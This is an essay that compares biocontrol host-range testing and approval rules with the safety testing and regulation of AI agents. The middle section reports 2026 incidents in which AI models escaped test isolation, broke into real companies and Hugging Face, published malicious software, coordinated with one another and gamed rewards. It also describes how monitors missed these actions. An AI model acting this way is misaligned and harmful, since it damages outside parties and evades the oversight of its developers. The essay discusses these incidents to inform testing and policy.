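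The five are also a selection of successes, so they can't show how often a refusal is a mistake. They do show that predicting an insect can feed on a plant is different from predicting it will harm that plant. In one leafy spurge infestation, an introduced flea beetle damaged 87% of the plants of a native spurge in 1999, and 36% of the heavily damaged plants died. By 2002 the beetle had greatly reduced the leafy spurge around them, and the native population had grown from 31 plants to 542. A test that predicted the attack would have been right, but rejecting the beetle because of it would probably have left the native spurge worse off.

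Cautious testing also delays releases, and some plants may die out in the meantime. Undark reports that testing and permits in the United States take three to 15 years and cost between $1 million and $2 million per biocontrol agent. An invasive gall wasp reached Hawaii in 2005 and began killing the native wiliwili tree, and people started banking seeds in case the tree died out. In 2008 Hawaii released a parasitoid that brought the wasp under control. The entomologist Mark Wright thinks the tree might otherwise be extinct by now.

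### What a clean result rules out

A regulator who sees no attacks in a test still has to ask how large a risk the test could have missed. The calculation is short. If the true chance of an attack in each trial is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no attacks in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual convention is to find the value of *p* that would leave only a 5% chance of seeing nothing:

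(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With ten trials, *p* is 1 − 0.05^(0.1), or 26%, so ten clean trials are compatible with an attack rate of one in four. When *n* is larger than about 30, *p* is close to 3/*n*, so lowering this upper limit to 1% takes about 300 clean trials.

| Trials with no event | Ceiling on the true rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | Replicates offering tagasaste to the broom seed beetle |
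| 10 | 26% | Mite species with no attack in the 2019 review |
| 26 | 11% | Fungi with no reported unexpected attack |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | AI replies with no example of a given fault |

The tagasaste mistake looks much less surprising given the first row. Even if the beetles had accepted the plant in 75% of replicates, there would have been a 6% chance that they accepted it in neither of the two original replicates.

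The records for mites and fungi need more careful interpretation, because some attacks may have gone unrecorded. The 2019 review lists no attacks by the ten mites, but Suckling and Sforza mention that one of them, *Aculus hyperici*, briefly established itself on a relative of St John's wort. The whole calculation depends on the count being zero, so a single overlooked case like this is enough to invalidate it.

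The last row comes from OpenAI. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 conversations from a public collection and had several of the company's models write new replies. They note that a fault with a true rate of about 0.003% would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. No host test can detect effects nearly that rare, but AI models also get far more use, and at that rate a million conversations would contain about 30 faults.

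The ceiling is valid only if the trials are independent and resemble what happens after release. Ten caged weevils from one mother may all share the same unusual preference, which would make them closer to one trial than to ten. The conversations are also imperfect trials, since about 3% consisted of a single greeting, which gives a model little opportunity to do anything wrong, and few involved the long, tool-using tasks that AI agents carry out. For the six kinds of fault most closely tied to such tasks, the forecasts were off by a factor about 37 times larger than for the other kinds.

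## Escape, spread, change and recall

Host-range tests are meant to inform the decision whether to release an organism, so they are of little use if it escapes first. This happened in Australia in 1995 with a virus that researchers were testing against rabbits.

### The virus that left its island

Australia had an estimated 300 million rabbits by 1995, according to CSIRO. The virus that causes myxomatosis had killed millions of them since the 1950s, but rabbits had become resistant to it. Researchers hoped to add a second virus, rabbit calicivirus, which had spread through Asia and Europe in the 1980s.

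*Rabbit calicivirus* (O'Brien and Thomas, 1998) describes the safety tests of the virus. From 1991, scientists in a high-security laboratory inoculated 33 species other than rabbits. Eighteen were native to Australia or New Zealand, including the koala, the emu and a kiwi, and the rest were introduced animals such as sheep, cats and hares. None became infected. In March 1995, researchers began trials on Wardang Island, 4 km off South Australia, to see how the virus spread among wild rabbits in their warrens. The official release was due in 1998.

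MLA's *Analysis of the Spread of Rabbit Calicivirus from Wardang Island through Mainland* (1996), a CSIRO study for the livestock industry, reconstructs the virus's escape. The experiment that led to the escape began on 13 September 1995. Warm weather a few days later brought out insects, which probably helped the virus reach other sites inside the quarantine area. Blowflies trapped just outside that area on 24 September later tested positive. On 29 September staff found an infected rabbit outside quarantine. They poisoned and fumigated the island's rabbits, ripped up warrens, and recorded the last active case there on 19 October.

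By then the virus was on the mainland. It was found opposite the island from 12 October and in the north-east of the state on 28 October. The north-eastern virus was genetically identical to the island's, while the one opposite the island differed slightly, so the virus probably reached the north-east directly from the island. The ages of the surviving rabbits suggest that it arrived there in the first half of October, about two weeks or more before anyone found it. Insects on the move from 12 to 14 October could have carried it.

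Biologists had known since at least 1991 that insects could carry this virus, so they had reason to doubt that a strip of sea would contain it. But the trial was meant to show how the virus spread outdoors, so it could hardly exclude the insects that spread it, and those realistic conditions allowed the virus to escape.

O'Brien and Thomas report no infection of another species, so the escape is not evidence that the host tests were wrong. By December 1995 the virus had spread through much of South Australia and into two other states. This left the government with less to decide, because a refusal could not have removed the virus. When the government later invited comments, 78% of the 472 responses favoured release, and ministers approved it in September 1996. The trade in wild rabbit meat had virtually ceased after the escape, a harm to people that no test on 33 animal species could have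 shown.

### AI models that reached real systems

In 2026, AI models broke into or acted against real systems during cybersecurity tests by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In such tests, an AI agent typically has to find a hidden piece of information in a simulated network. Testers switch off some safeguards to find out what an attacker could do with the model.

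In the largest case, in July, several OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for answers to their exercises. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

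OpenAI had warnings before the intrusion. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team noticed AI agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity knocked out a shared internal system. The people who handled the outage did not know about the messages, so they rebuilt the system and testing resumed. By 11 July the models were inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI's own alarm went off three days later.

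OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 entered the database of a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real.

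Anthropic later found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered a third party's machine and read one person's personal information. The model had accidentally made its exercise impossible to complete and tried eight times to quit, but a fault in the test software kept it running.

Irregular also ran the tests in which Google's and Meta's models broke into real companies. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems and stopped once it recognised that they were real. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that it reportedly took no information. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) cites an unnamed source who said that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had changed another company's internal systems. Meta confirmed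 an incident on 6 August and promised a full account.

AISI had deliberately given its AI agents internet access, so none of them escaped from a sandbox. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, the supply-chain attack by Mythos 5 described earlier, the software's maintainer refused the malicious code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

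The time to discovery varied from days to months:

| Tester | What the models reached | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | People and projects on a code-sharing site | Up to 3 days |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face's production servers | About 8 days |
| Google | Three companies' systems | About 2 months |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | Three organisations' systems | Up to about 3 months |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | A third party's machine | About 7 months |

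The two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had noticed nothing. Anthropic's first search, of 141,006 test runs, missed a batch of records that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then screened about 481 million records and found no further case as serious. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* that Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, said she was taken aback by how long detection took and by the lack of live monitoring.

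A monitor that only reads records afterwards might not have helped much. When Anthropic tried one on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

### What the tests before release had missed

Anthropic concedes that its "pre-release auditing did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. After a longer investigation, it withdrew its claim that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief.

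The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. In most of those runs the model had no occasion to do the same, so the figure is a poor guide to what a model does when it has one. Mythos 5 acted harmfully in roughly 80% of runs of the simulated exercise with no permitted solution, which Anthropic built to recreate the circumstances. Two newer models did so in roughly 30%. These rates are probably too high, because the software running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Even so, a model can look very safe on average and be dangerous in a situation that few tests contain.

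The companies have since changed how they test. Anthropic paused cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and built a monitor that blocks escape attempts before they take effect. The company's outside testers must now check the isolation before every evaluation, watch runs live, and state the limits of an exercise as instructions. For example, they should tell the model in the prompt not to use the internet, rather than that it has no internet access.

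OpenAI isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible and paused some training. It now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models in all training and evaluation that involves tools. If one of the most severe alerts is triggered, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. AISI admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It will now require a justification each time such access is given.

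Under one of the new rules, Anthropic asks its partners to confirm that every exercise can be solved, because AI agents faced with an impossible task often look for a way around it. This makes testing safer but removes the condition that exposed the problem. Anthropic's answer is to run impossible exercises separately on a simulated internet, though a model may notice that the environment isn't real.

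### Spread across borders and between AI agents

After it escaped, the rabbit virus spread across Queensland at 91 km a month or more, according to *The impact of rabbit haemorrhagic disease on wild rabbit (Oryctolagus cuniculus) populations* (Story, Berman and colleagues, 2004). New Zealand consulted its public, who were much more evenly divided than Australians, and its government decided in July 1997 not to introduce the virus. It appeared there in August anyway. As with the cactus moth's arrival in Florida, one country's programme had determined the outcome for another.

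AI models spread when people copy their weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run it. Developers of hosted models keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests, while developers of open-weight models publish the weights for download.

A downloaded copy may lack much of what made the tested product safe. Anthropic's generally available models, for example, come with separate programs that check inputs and outputs and block prohibited hacking. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave such programs out, train the model further or connect it to any tools they like. The developer's tests apply only to copies that keep the original set-up, and the developer cannot know which those are. OpenAI expects that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon match the capabilities behind the Hugging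 Face break-in.

Model weights do nothing until someone runs them, so their spread depends on people and not on insects or wind. But discoveries can pass between AI agents without anyone copying a model. In the OpenAI case, AI agents working on separate exercises shared their findings and adopted one another's goals. Of the exercises they discussed during the Hugging Face break-in, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some AI agents read the messages and declined to take part. In AISI's tests, one AI agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and reused them. Testing one AI agent at a time in a fresh environment would not show any of this.

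### What changes after the test

Host range could also evolve once a biocontrol agent is in the field, but the cases described so far show little sign of this. The four known false negatives in weed control all have other likely explanations. Researchers ruled out evolution in one of them, the broom seed beetle, by comparing beetles from New Zealand with those from the original British site. This is good evidence, but only for one insect over about 15 years. Ruling out slower change in others would take the same comparison for many more species.

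Viruses can change faster. O'Brien and Thomas note that within two years of the myxoma virus's release in Australia, researchers had detected changes in its virulence, as well as rabbits with genetic resistance. Both altered how well the virus killed rabbits, but a biocontrol agent can lose much of its effect on the target while its host range, the set of species it can attack, stays the same.

An AI agent can change in an afternoon, when someone gives it a new model, tool, memory or permission. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write its behaviour *B* as

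*B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*)

where *M* is the model's weights, *S* is the harness, including its prompt, memory and tools, and *C* is the setting, meaning its users, tasks and oversight. A test of *M* alone determines *B* only if *S* and *C* stay fixed or make no difference. They imagine two medical assistants built on the same model. One answers a question about a drug interaction at once, while the other has to ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies first. A test of the model could not tell them apart.

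The parts also interact. Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three models the same four set-ups and had coders score 180 transcripts. A prompt designed to help users check the answers raised one model to the top score and had no measurable effect on another. The experiment did not measure harm, but it shows that a safeguard tested with one model may not work with another.

The best evidence on harm comes from the 2026 incidents. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during these exercises could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and prompt. Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 incident from several points with small edits. Without any edit, the model went on to read from or attack the real company's system in about 69% of replays. Adding a banner saying that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, nearly all of it reading. An explicit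 prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero, even though the weights were the same throughout.

New weights can shift behaviour in more than one direction at once. Across four successive versions of Claude Opus, from 4.6 to 5, Anthropic's two recreated scenarios gave these results:

| Version | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
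| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |

The sandbox test alone would have shown steady improvement, but in the hacking exercise Opus 4.8 did worse than the two versions before it. Anthropic warns against reading too much into the exact ranking of its models, because the results depend on details of the automated tester.

Behaviour can also shift within a single training run. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. For example, it wrote notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer.

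### Stopping, withdrawing and undoing

Nobody can withdraw an established insect or virus, even if the values that justified its release change. On Wardang Island, staff killed most of the rabbits and ended the outbreak there, but the virus had already spread beyond the island. O'Brien and Thomas also point to myxomatosis, which causes painful infections and usually takes two weeks to kill. Many people no longer find that acceptable, but nobody can stop the disease.

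A hosted model is easier to stop, because its developer can shut it off for everyone. AISI ended all its runs within about an hour of the alert. A developer that has published the weights can take down its copy and release a safer version, but people who already downloaded the old one can keep using it. In this respect, releasing open weights is more like releasing an insect than launching a hosted product.

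Stopping the model also doesn't undo what it has done. PyPI, the public registry where Mythos 5 published its package, automatically removed the package after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 systems and the model had used stolen credentials to get into a security company's infrastructure. Opus 4.7 apparently deleted a real user's account, and OpenAI's models copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Stolen passwords can be replaced and some deleted records can be restored, but data that strangers have read can't be made private again.

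Cleaning up after an AI agent often depends on outsiders. AISI needed help from GitHub, the code-sharing site, to remove what its AI agents had left there and to notify the people the agents had contacted. Until this material is removed, other AI agents can find it, as happened during AISI's tests. A developer that withdraws an AI agent therefore also has to trace the accounts, files and messages it created, which is only possible if the harness kept a record of them.

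### Which changes should trigger a new test

The rules below are inferred from these cases, and nobody has tested whether they would catch harmful changes in practice. They match each change to the evidence it makes obsolete.

| Change | What to test again | Why |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or further training | The whole test list | Opus 4.8 improved on one test and got worse on another |
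| New tool, permission or network access | Every non-target that is newly within reach | AISI kept an old judgement about internet access for too long |
| New prompt, harness or monitor | Cases in which the old one had prevented harm | OpenAI's 100-fold difference |
| Shared memory or messages | Several AI agents together, over many runs | AI agents adopted one another's goals |
| More time or computing effort for each task | Blocked and impossible tasks | Very long reasoning drove most of the Hugging Face break-in |
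| New customers or kind of work | The choice of non-targets | The cactus moth was safe only where no native prickly pears grew |

Even a change that seems only to improve safety, such as removing a permission, may need a test. It can make a routine task impossible, and AI agents facing impossible tasks caused much of the trouble in 2026. For example, a developer that removes an AI agent's access to a database should check what the agent does when a user asks for something stored there.

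Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Three models, four harnesses and five sets of tools make 60 different AI agents. Testing each part once would take only 12 tests, but the results from Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest that this would miss interactions between the parts. A reasonable compromise would be to run a short set of the most revealing cases after every change, and the full list after a new model, a large increase in access or a bad result in the short set.

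Evidence can go out of date even when the AI agent stays the same. An incident at one company may reveal a situation that nobody else had thought to test, which is a reason to add it to the test list and to search old records for it. Anthropic found its January incident only because OpenAI published its own in July.

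## Who approves a release, and on what evidence

In July 2020, Australia's agriculture department judged that a North American weevil had a moderate chance of affecting plants other than its target. It recommended releasing the weevil anyway, expecting the damage to be too slight to notice. Tests can show what an insect eats, but someone still has to decide how much harm is acceptable. That decision usually falls to a government for biocontrol agents and to the developer for AI agents.

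### One weevil's route to release

The weevil *Listronotus appendiculatus* feeds on the fruit of sagittaria and arrowhead, two American water weeds that clog irrigation channels in Australia. According to the Goulburn Broken Catchment Management Authority's *Sagittaria Biocontrol Overview*, the Victorian government began looking for the weeds' natural enemies in 2009–10.

The federal Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry has a ten-step procedure. Its *Revised Guidelines for the Introduction of Exotic Biological Control Agents* (2022) require a committee of officials to approve the weed as a target before anyone applies for a release. The committee at the time approved both weeds on 26 November 2015. Researchers draw up the test list themselves, and nobody has to approve it, though the guidelines recommend Wapshere's method or one of its revisions. If the applicants publish the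 list, comments go to them, not to the department.

The Department of Agriculture, Water and the Environment's *Final risk analysis report for the release of Listronotus appendiculatus* (2020) describes the applicants' tests of the weevil on 11 non-target plants, including most of the target weeds' relatives in Australia. The main concern was *Damasonium minus*, a native water plant. In no-choice tests, weevils laid an average of 3.4 eggs on it and 76.3 on sagittaria, a target weed. When researchers tied eggs to the flowering stems, 17.5% grew into adults on the native plant, compared with 43% on sagittaria.

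Paynter's relative performance score multiplies relative survival (17.5 ÷ 43 = 0.41) by relative egg-laying (3.4 ÷ 76.3 = 0.04), which gives about 0.02. In the New Zealand data, no insect attacked a plant with a score below 0.33. Field surveys in the southern United States also found the weevil only on the two weeds.

The department rated the likelihood of off-target effects as moderate, which on its scale means a chance of roughly 30% to 70%. It then rated the consequences and used a table to combine the two ratings into a risk. At a moderate likelihood, "very low" consequences give a very low risk, which is the highest Australia accepts, and "low" consequences give a low risk, which is too high. The department rated the weevil's consequences "negligible", which gives a negligible risk whatever the likelihood.

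The department chose it because the weevil ate little of the native plant's seed and killed none of the plants. It also noted that *Damasonium* is a major rice weed that farmers already spray. Native thistles had also once been considered of little value, but this time the researchers had measured the weevil's breeding and the seed loss on the native plant.

State agencies and CSIRO saw a draft in September 2019, and none objected. The public had 30 days to comment from 28 April 2020, and one person, Penelope Greenslade, did. She was concerned about *Astonia australiensis*, which is related to the weeds and grows only on Cape York, in the far north. The applicants had tried to test it, but its seeds did not germinate. The department replied that the plant's range did not overlap with the weeds' range.

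This reply holds only if the weeds stay where they are. Sagittaria already grows as far north as Townsville, and the department assumes that only the environment will limit the weevil's spread. Most unpredicted attacks in weed control have been on plants that nobody tested. The weevil's poor performance on other relatives suggests that a serious attack on *Astonia* is unlikely, but no test has confirmed this.

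After the final report, the weevil still needed a separate approval under environmental law. Landcare NSW's *Biological control of Sagittaria 2021* describes releases at more than 20 sites in late 2021 and 2022, about 12 years after the search began.

### Where the time goes

Three other Australian cases suggest that the formal decision takes up little of this time. They concern a fungus for controlling wandering trad (a creeping plant that smothers forest floors), a weevil for the water weed cabomba, and a rust fungus for lantana.

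| Biocontrol agent | Target approved | Draft report | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagittaria weevil | November 2015 | April 2020 | July 2020 |
| Wandering trad fungus | December 2015 | October 2018 | December 2018 |
| Cabomba weevil | 2005 | November 2020 | February 2021 |
| Lantana rust | Treated as approved | February 2026 | April 2026 |

Most of the cabomba delay, which looks like the worst, had nothing to do with regulators. CSIRO's *Application to release the cabomba weevil Hydrotimetes natans* (2020) explains that the first imported weevils failed to breed in quarantine, and the project stopped in 2006. CSIRO applied in May 2020, and the Department of Agriculture (2021) recommended release nine months later.

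The wandering trad fungus took longer to assess. Morin first submitted CSIRO's case for release in November 2016 and revised it twice (*Information package to support application to release the white smut-like fungus*, 2017). The department's final report came out just over two years after the first submission (Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry, *Kordyana brasiliensis for the biological control of Tradescantia fluminensis*).

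New Zealand had approved the same fungus in 2013, relying on tests of 20 non-target species in Brazil. New Zealand has no native plants in the weed's family, but Australia has many, so CSIRO ran further tests on 28 species and cultivars. New Zealand did not release the fungus until March 2018.

Researchers also reject candidates before a regulator sees them, so a count of official refusals would miss much of the screening. CSIRO's programme dropped two moths because they fed on other water plants in tests. Lubanga and Kwong (2023) report in *Listronotus frontalis* that a release application for a relative of the sagittaria weevil is on hold because the insect's safety to native plants is uncertain.

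### Paterson's curse and the Australian standard

Australia approves targets separately because people can disagree about whether a plant is a weed. Paterson's curse is a Mediterranean plant that can poison livestock, but beekeepers valued its nectar, and graziers in some dry areas used it as fodder and called it Salvation Jane. In 1980, after CSIRO had begun releasing insects against it, a group of beekeepers and graziers obtained a court injunction to stop the programme.

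Parliament responded with the Biological Control Act 1984. The Act created a public process for settling such conflicts, with an inquiry if necessary, and protected approved programmes from similar lawsuits. An inquiry then found that controlling Paterson's curse would bring more benefit than loss, and CSIRO resumed releases in 1988.

Most applications now go through later biosecurity and environmental laws, but the two decisions are still made separately. The committee decides whether controlling the weed is in the national interest. The department then considers only off-target effects, and must find the risk "very low or negligible", according to the Department of Agriculture's *Biological control agents*. When Greenslade asked how much damage the two water weeds did and whether the weevil would control them, the department replied that both questions were outside the scope of its analysis.

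Judging a biocontrol agent's risk without considering its benefits keeps enthusiasm for a project from influencing the safety assessment. It also means that an agent with a "low" risk fails even if it would save a threatened forest, while one with a "negligible" risk can pass even if it is unlikely to control the weed.

A target's approval can also become outdated. *Target Species for Biological Control*, an official list, recommended a formal review of the lantana and prickly pear programmes, which began in 1914, because the public interest might have changed. The Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's *Final risk analysis report for the release of Puccinia lantanae* (2026) still treats lantana as approved because its programme is older than the approval process.

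The rust went through much more testing. Researchers exposed 55 non-target species to heavy doses, and none proved fully susceptible. Two species of *Verbena* sometimes developed disease but recovered. But the researchers aimed to test only six plants of each species. If the rust could infect 39% of a species' plants under those conditions, there would still be a 5% chance that none of the six became infected. The department's guidelines set no minimum number of plants, and nobody commented on the draft.

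### Other countries' rules

Under New Zealand's Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act 1996, the Environmental Protection Authority must refuse an organism that fails minimum standards, for example because it is likely to significantly displace a native species from its natural habitat or cause significant harm to human health. If an organism meets the standards, the authority can approve it when the expected benefits outweigh the harms. Members of the public can make submissions and ask to speak at a hearing.

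In the United States, researchers working on biological control of weeds can send their list of test plants to the Technical Advisory Group for comment before starting years of tests. The group, made up mainly of specialists from federal agencies, also reviews the later request for release, but it only gives advice. The Department of Agriculture issues the permit after an environmental assessment and, where protected species might be at risk, consultation with wildlife officials under the Endangered Species Act.

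A favourable recommendation may not lead to a quick release. CABI (2024), an international research organisation, reports that the group recommended releasing a weevil to control flowering rush in July 2022, and that Canada also approved it. A quarantine laboratory in Montana reared the weevils, but the first release was planned for Canada in spring 2024.

Governments also have an international guide to importing and releasing biocontrol agents, FAO's *ISPM 3* (2005), which they revised from a 1995 code of conduct. Australia follows it in its risk analyses. The guide does not cover microbes meant to control vertebrates, so it would not apply to a release like that of the rabbit virus.

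The European Union has no common approval procedure for insects and mites used in biological control. National rules on plant health and wildlife differ, even though insects cross borders. Microbes sold for pest control, however, need approval as pesticides. Devos and colleagues want a more consistent level of protection across kinds of product. They also describe a general testing sequence that starts with a worst case in the laboratory and moves to more realistic conditions only if researchers cannot rule out the risk.

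In every country with a formal procedure, the applicant supplies most of the evidence. The procedures are weakest after release. Australia's ten steps do not include monitoring for off-target effects. The department will reconsider an analysis if new evidence appears, but by then the insect may be impossible to remove. In the application, Morin promised to monitor the fungus closely for one growing season, which is long enough to see whether it has established itself but not whether a native plant is declining.

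### The rules for AI in December 2026

In an earlier edition of the AI Agent Index, which covered 67 agents, fewer than 10% of developers reported external safety evaluations, according to AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025). Several laws now require more disclosure, but the American ones do not require government approval before release.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects whistleblowers as well.

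New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

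All three laws mainly address disasters. California's defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most known off-target effects of 2026 were far smaller. A developer could probably comply with the law without testing whether its AI agent deletes strangers' files.

The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring a permit, but only for some tests. A company that wants to test certain high-risk systems in real conditions, such as software for screening job applicants, must get a national authority to approve its plan. It generally also needs the consent of the people involved, and must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Before selling most high-risk systems, a company assesses its own compliance. It must then monitor them and report serious incidents. Most high-risk rules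 were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of them until December 2027. An AI agent that books travel or edits code would not normally count as high-risk.

| | Biological control in Australia | Biological control in New Zealand | State AI laws | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government approval before release | Required | Required | Not required | Required for some live tests, rarely for sale |
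| Who supplies the evidence | Applicant | Applicant | Developer | Developer |
| Outside review before release | State agencies, CSIRO and the public | Regulator and the public, with hearings | Not required | Required for a few systems |
| Benefits weighed against risks | When approving the target | When approving the release | No | Not case by case |
| Duties after release | No standard monitoring step | Usually none | Incident reports, and audits in Illinois from 2028 | Monitoring and incident reports |

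The strongest requirements in the AI laws apply after release, where the biological rules are weakest. But an incident can't be reported until someone notices it, and in 2026 developers sometimes took months to notice.

Some companies have added their own approval steps. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. The company now reviews a model before moving it from research to internal use, and again before release. Like an application to release an insect, a safety case requires those who want to proceed to explain why it is safe. But OpenAI both makes the case and decides whether it is good enough, and it profits from the release.

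An outside review can expose weaknesses in such a case. In October 2026 METR published its review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it. METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

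METR saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the published report, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But METR had no power to stop a release, and its review appeared about three months after the date the claim concerned.

### The case against prior approval

The most common objection to official review is that it delays release while the pest goes on doing damage. Even when the review itself is short, it can lengthen the testing beforehand, because researchers test some plants, such as many of the acacias, mainly to satisfy regulators.

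Even a short review could be too long for AI models. The cabomba decision took nine months, while Anthropic announced three versions of one model within five months. If every version needed a permit, developers might keep using an older, less safe model while they waited, or skip small improvements. A regulator could limit this by reviewing only large changes, but it would have to decide which changes count as large.

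Requiring approval before release can also block useful insects. People can blame a regulator for approving an insect that damages a native plant, but few ever learn what good a refused insect would have done. This encourages regulators to refuse too often, and at least five successful biocontrol programmes in the United States would probably not get permits today. New Zealand's system reduces the problem by making the regulator consider benefits, although applicants have a reason to exaggerate them.

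Another objection is that regulators may know less than the people they regulate. Australia's department relies mainly on the applicant's data and consults CSIRO, which was the applicant for the cabomba weevil and the trad fungus. In AI, a few companies have most of the expertise and nearly all of the access to unreleased models. A government office without either could end up approving whatever paperwork it received. The UK AI Security Institute shows that a government can build the expertise, but the institute still depends on developers for access to unreleased models.

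The argument for prior approval is that the people who gain from a release are often not the ones who would be harmed. Companies sold the Asian ladybird across Europe without having to consider native beetles, and an AI developer has no contract with the owners of most websites its agents can reach. It is uncertain how much approval rules have reduced such harm, because test methods also improved over the same period.

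Approval in advance is most useful when a release is hard to reverse, as it is for insects and open-weight models. For a hosted model, monitoring after release can catch some of what a review misses.

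## Whether the comparison between organisms and AI agents holds

Host-range tests work because of certain facts about insects and about how people release them. To borrow the method for AI agents, a developer would need an argument like this:

1. An AI agent's off-target behaviour comes from a disposition that is stable enough to sample.
2. Harm clusters near the target, so testers can work outwards and stop when the harm stops.
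3. Test conditions err towards caution, making the AI agent look more dangerous than it is.
4. The AI agent that developers test is the one they release.
5. Someone records what happens after release, so testers learn how often they are wrong.

If all five premises hold, clean test results before release are good evidence that the AI agent will rarely harm non-targets. None is clearly true of AI agents today, but the argument may not need all five, and weaker versions of some would be enough.

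### A disposition that tests can sample

An insect's digestion limits what it can eat, and digestion changes slowly. An AI agent has no comparable limit. Adding one sentence about scope reduced the share of runs in which GPT-6 Astra carried out a full attack from about half to less than a tenth. A sceptic could say that such a model has no disposition to measure, only reactions to prompts.

But insects react to circumstances too. A beetle that ignores a plant may eat it once the weed has gone, so biologists report the circumstances along with the result. Testers of AI agents can do the same. They don't need an AI agent to behave the same way everywhere, only to do harm at a fairly steady rate in a given kind of situation. The overall rate is then a sum over all the kinds of situation it meets:

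overall rate of harm = sum of (share of tasks in a situation × rate of harm in that situation)

Suppose that one task in 10,000 is impossible to finish within the rules, and that the AI agent does harm in 80% of those tasks and in no others. Its overall rate of harm is then 8 in 100,000 tasks. A tester who ran 1,000 randomly chosen tasks would have about a 92% chance of seeing no harm, while one who ran ten impossible tasks would almost certainly see some.

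*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, provides some evidence for this weaker premise. It found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both tended to force their way past obstacles, for example by trying to gain more access, instead of asking the user. These models come from different companies, so the pattern isn't peculiar to one developer's training. But the finding comes from records of ordinary runs, not from an experiment that varied the obstacles.

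Testers need some version of this premise, because no test could help if an AI agent's behaviour in one run gave no information about its behaviour in the next.

### Harm near the target

Nobody has shown that any measure of distance predicts which systems an AI agent will damage, and some harms may not arise in any single system. In a hazard like those in *SEAM*, an AI agent places a lunch order without taking into account a note in another application that says a guest is allergic to nuts. Ranking the applications by distance would not reveal this danger, because the order and the note are each harmless on their own.

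*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), a paper about software that grades AI agents' work, adds that people often can't anticipate side effects before an agent attempts the task. It recommends separately searching the record of each run for actions nobody requested, such as putting extra items in a shopping cart.

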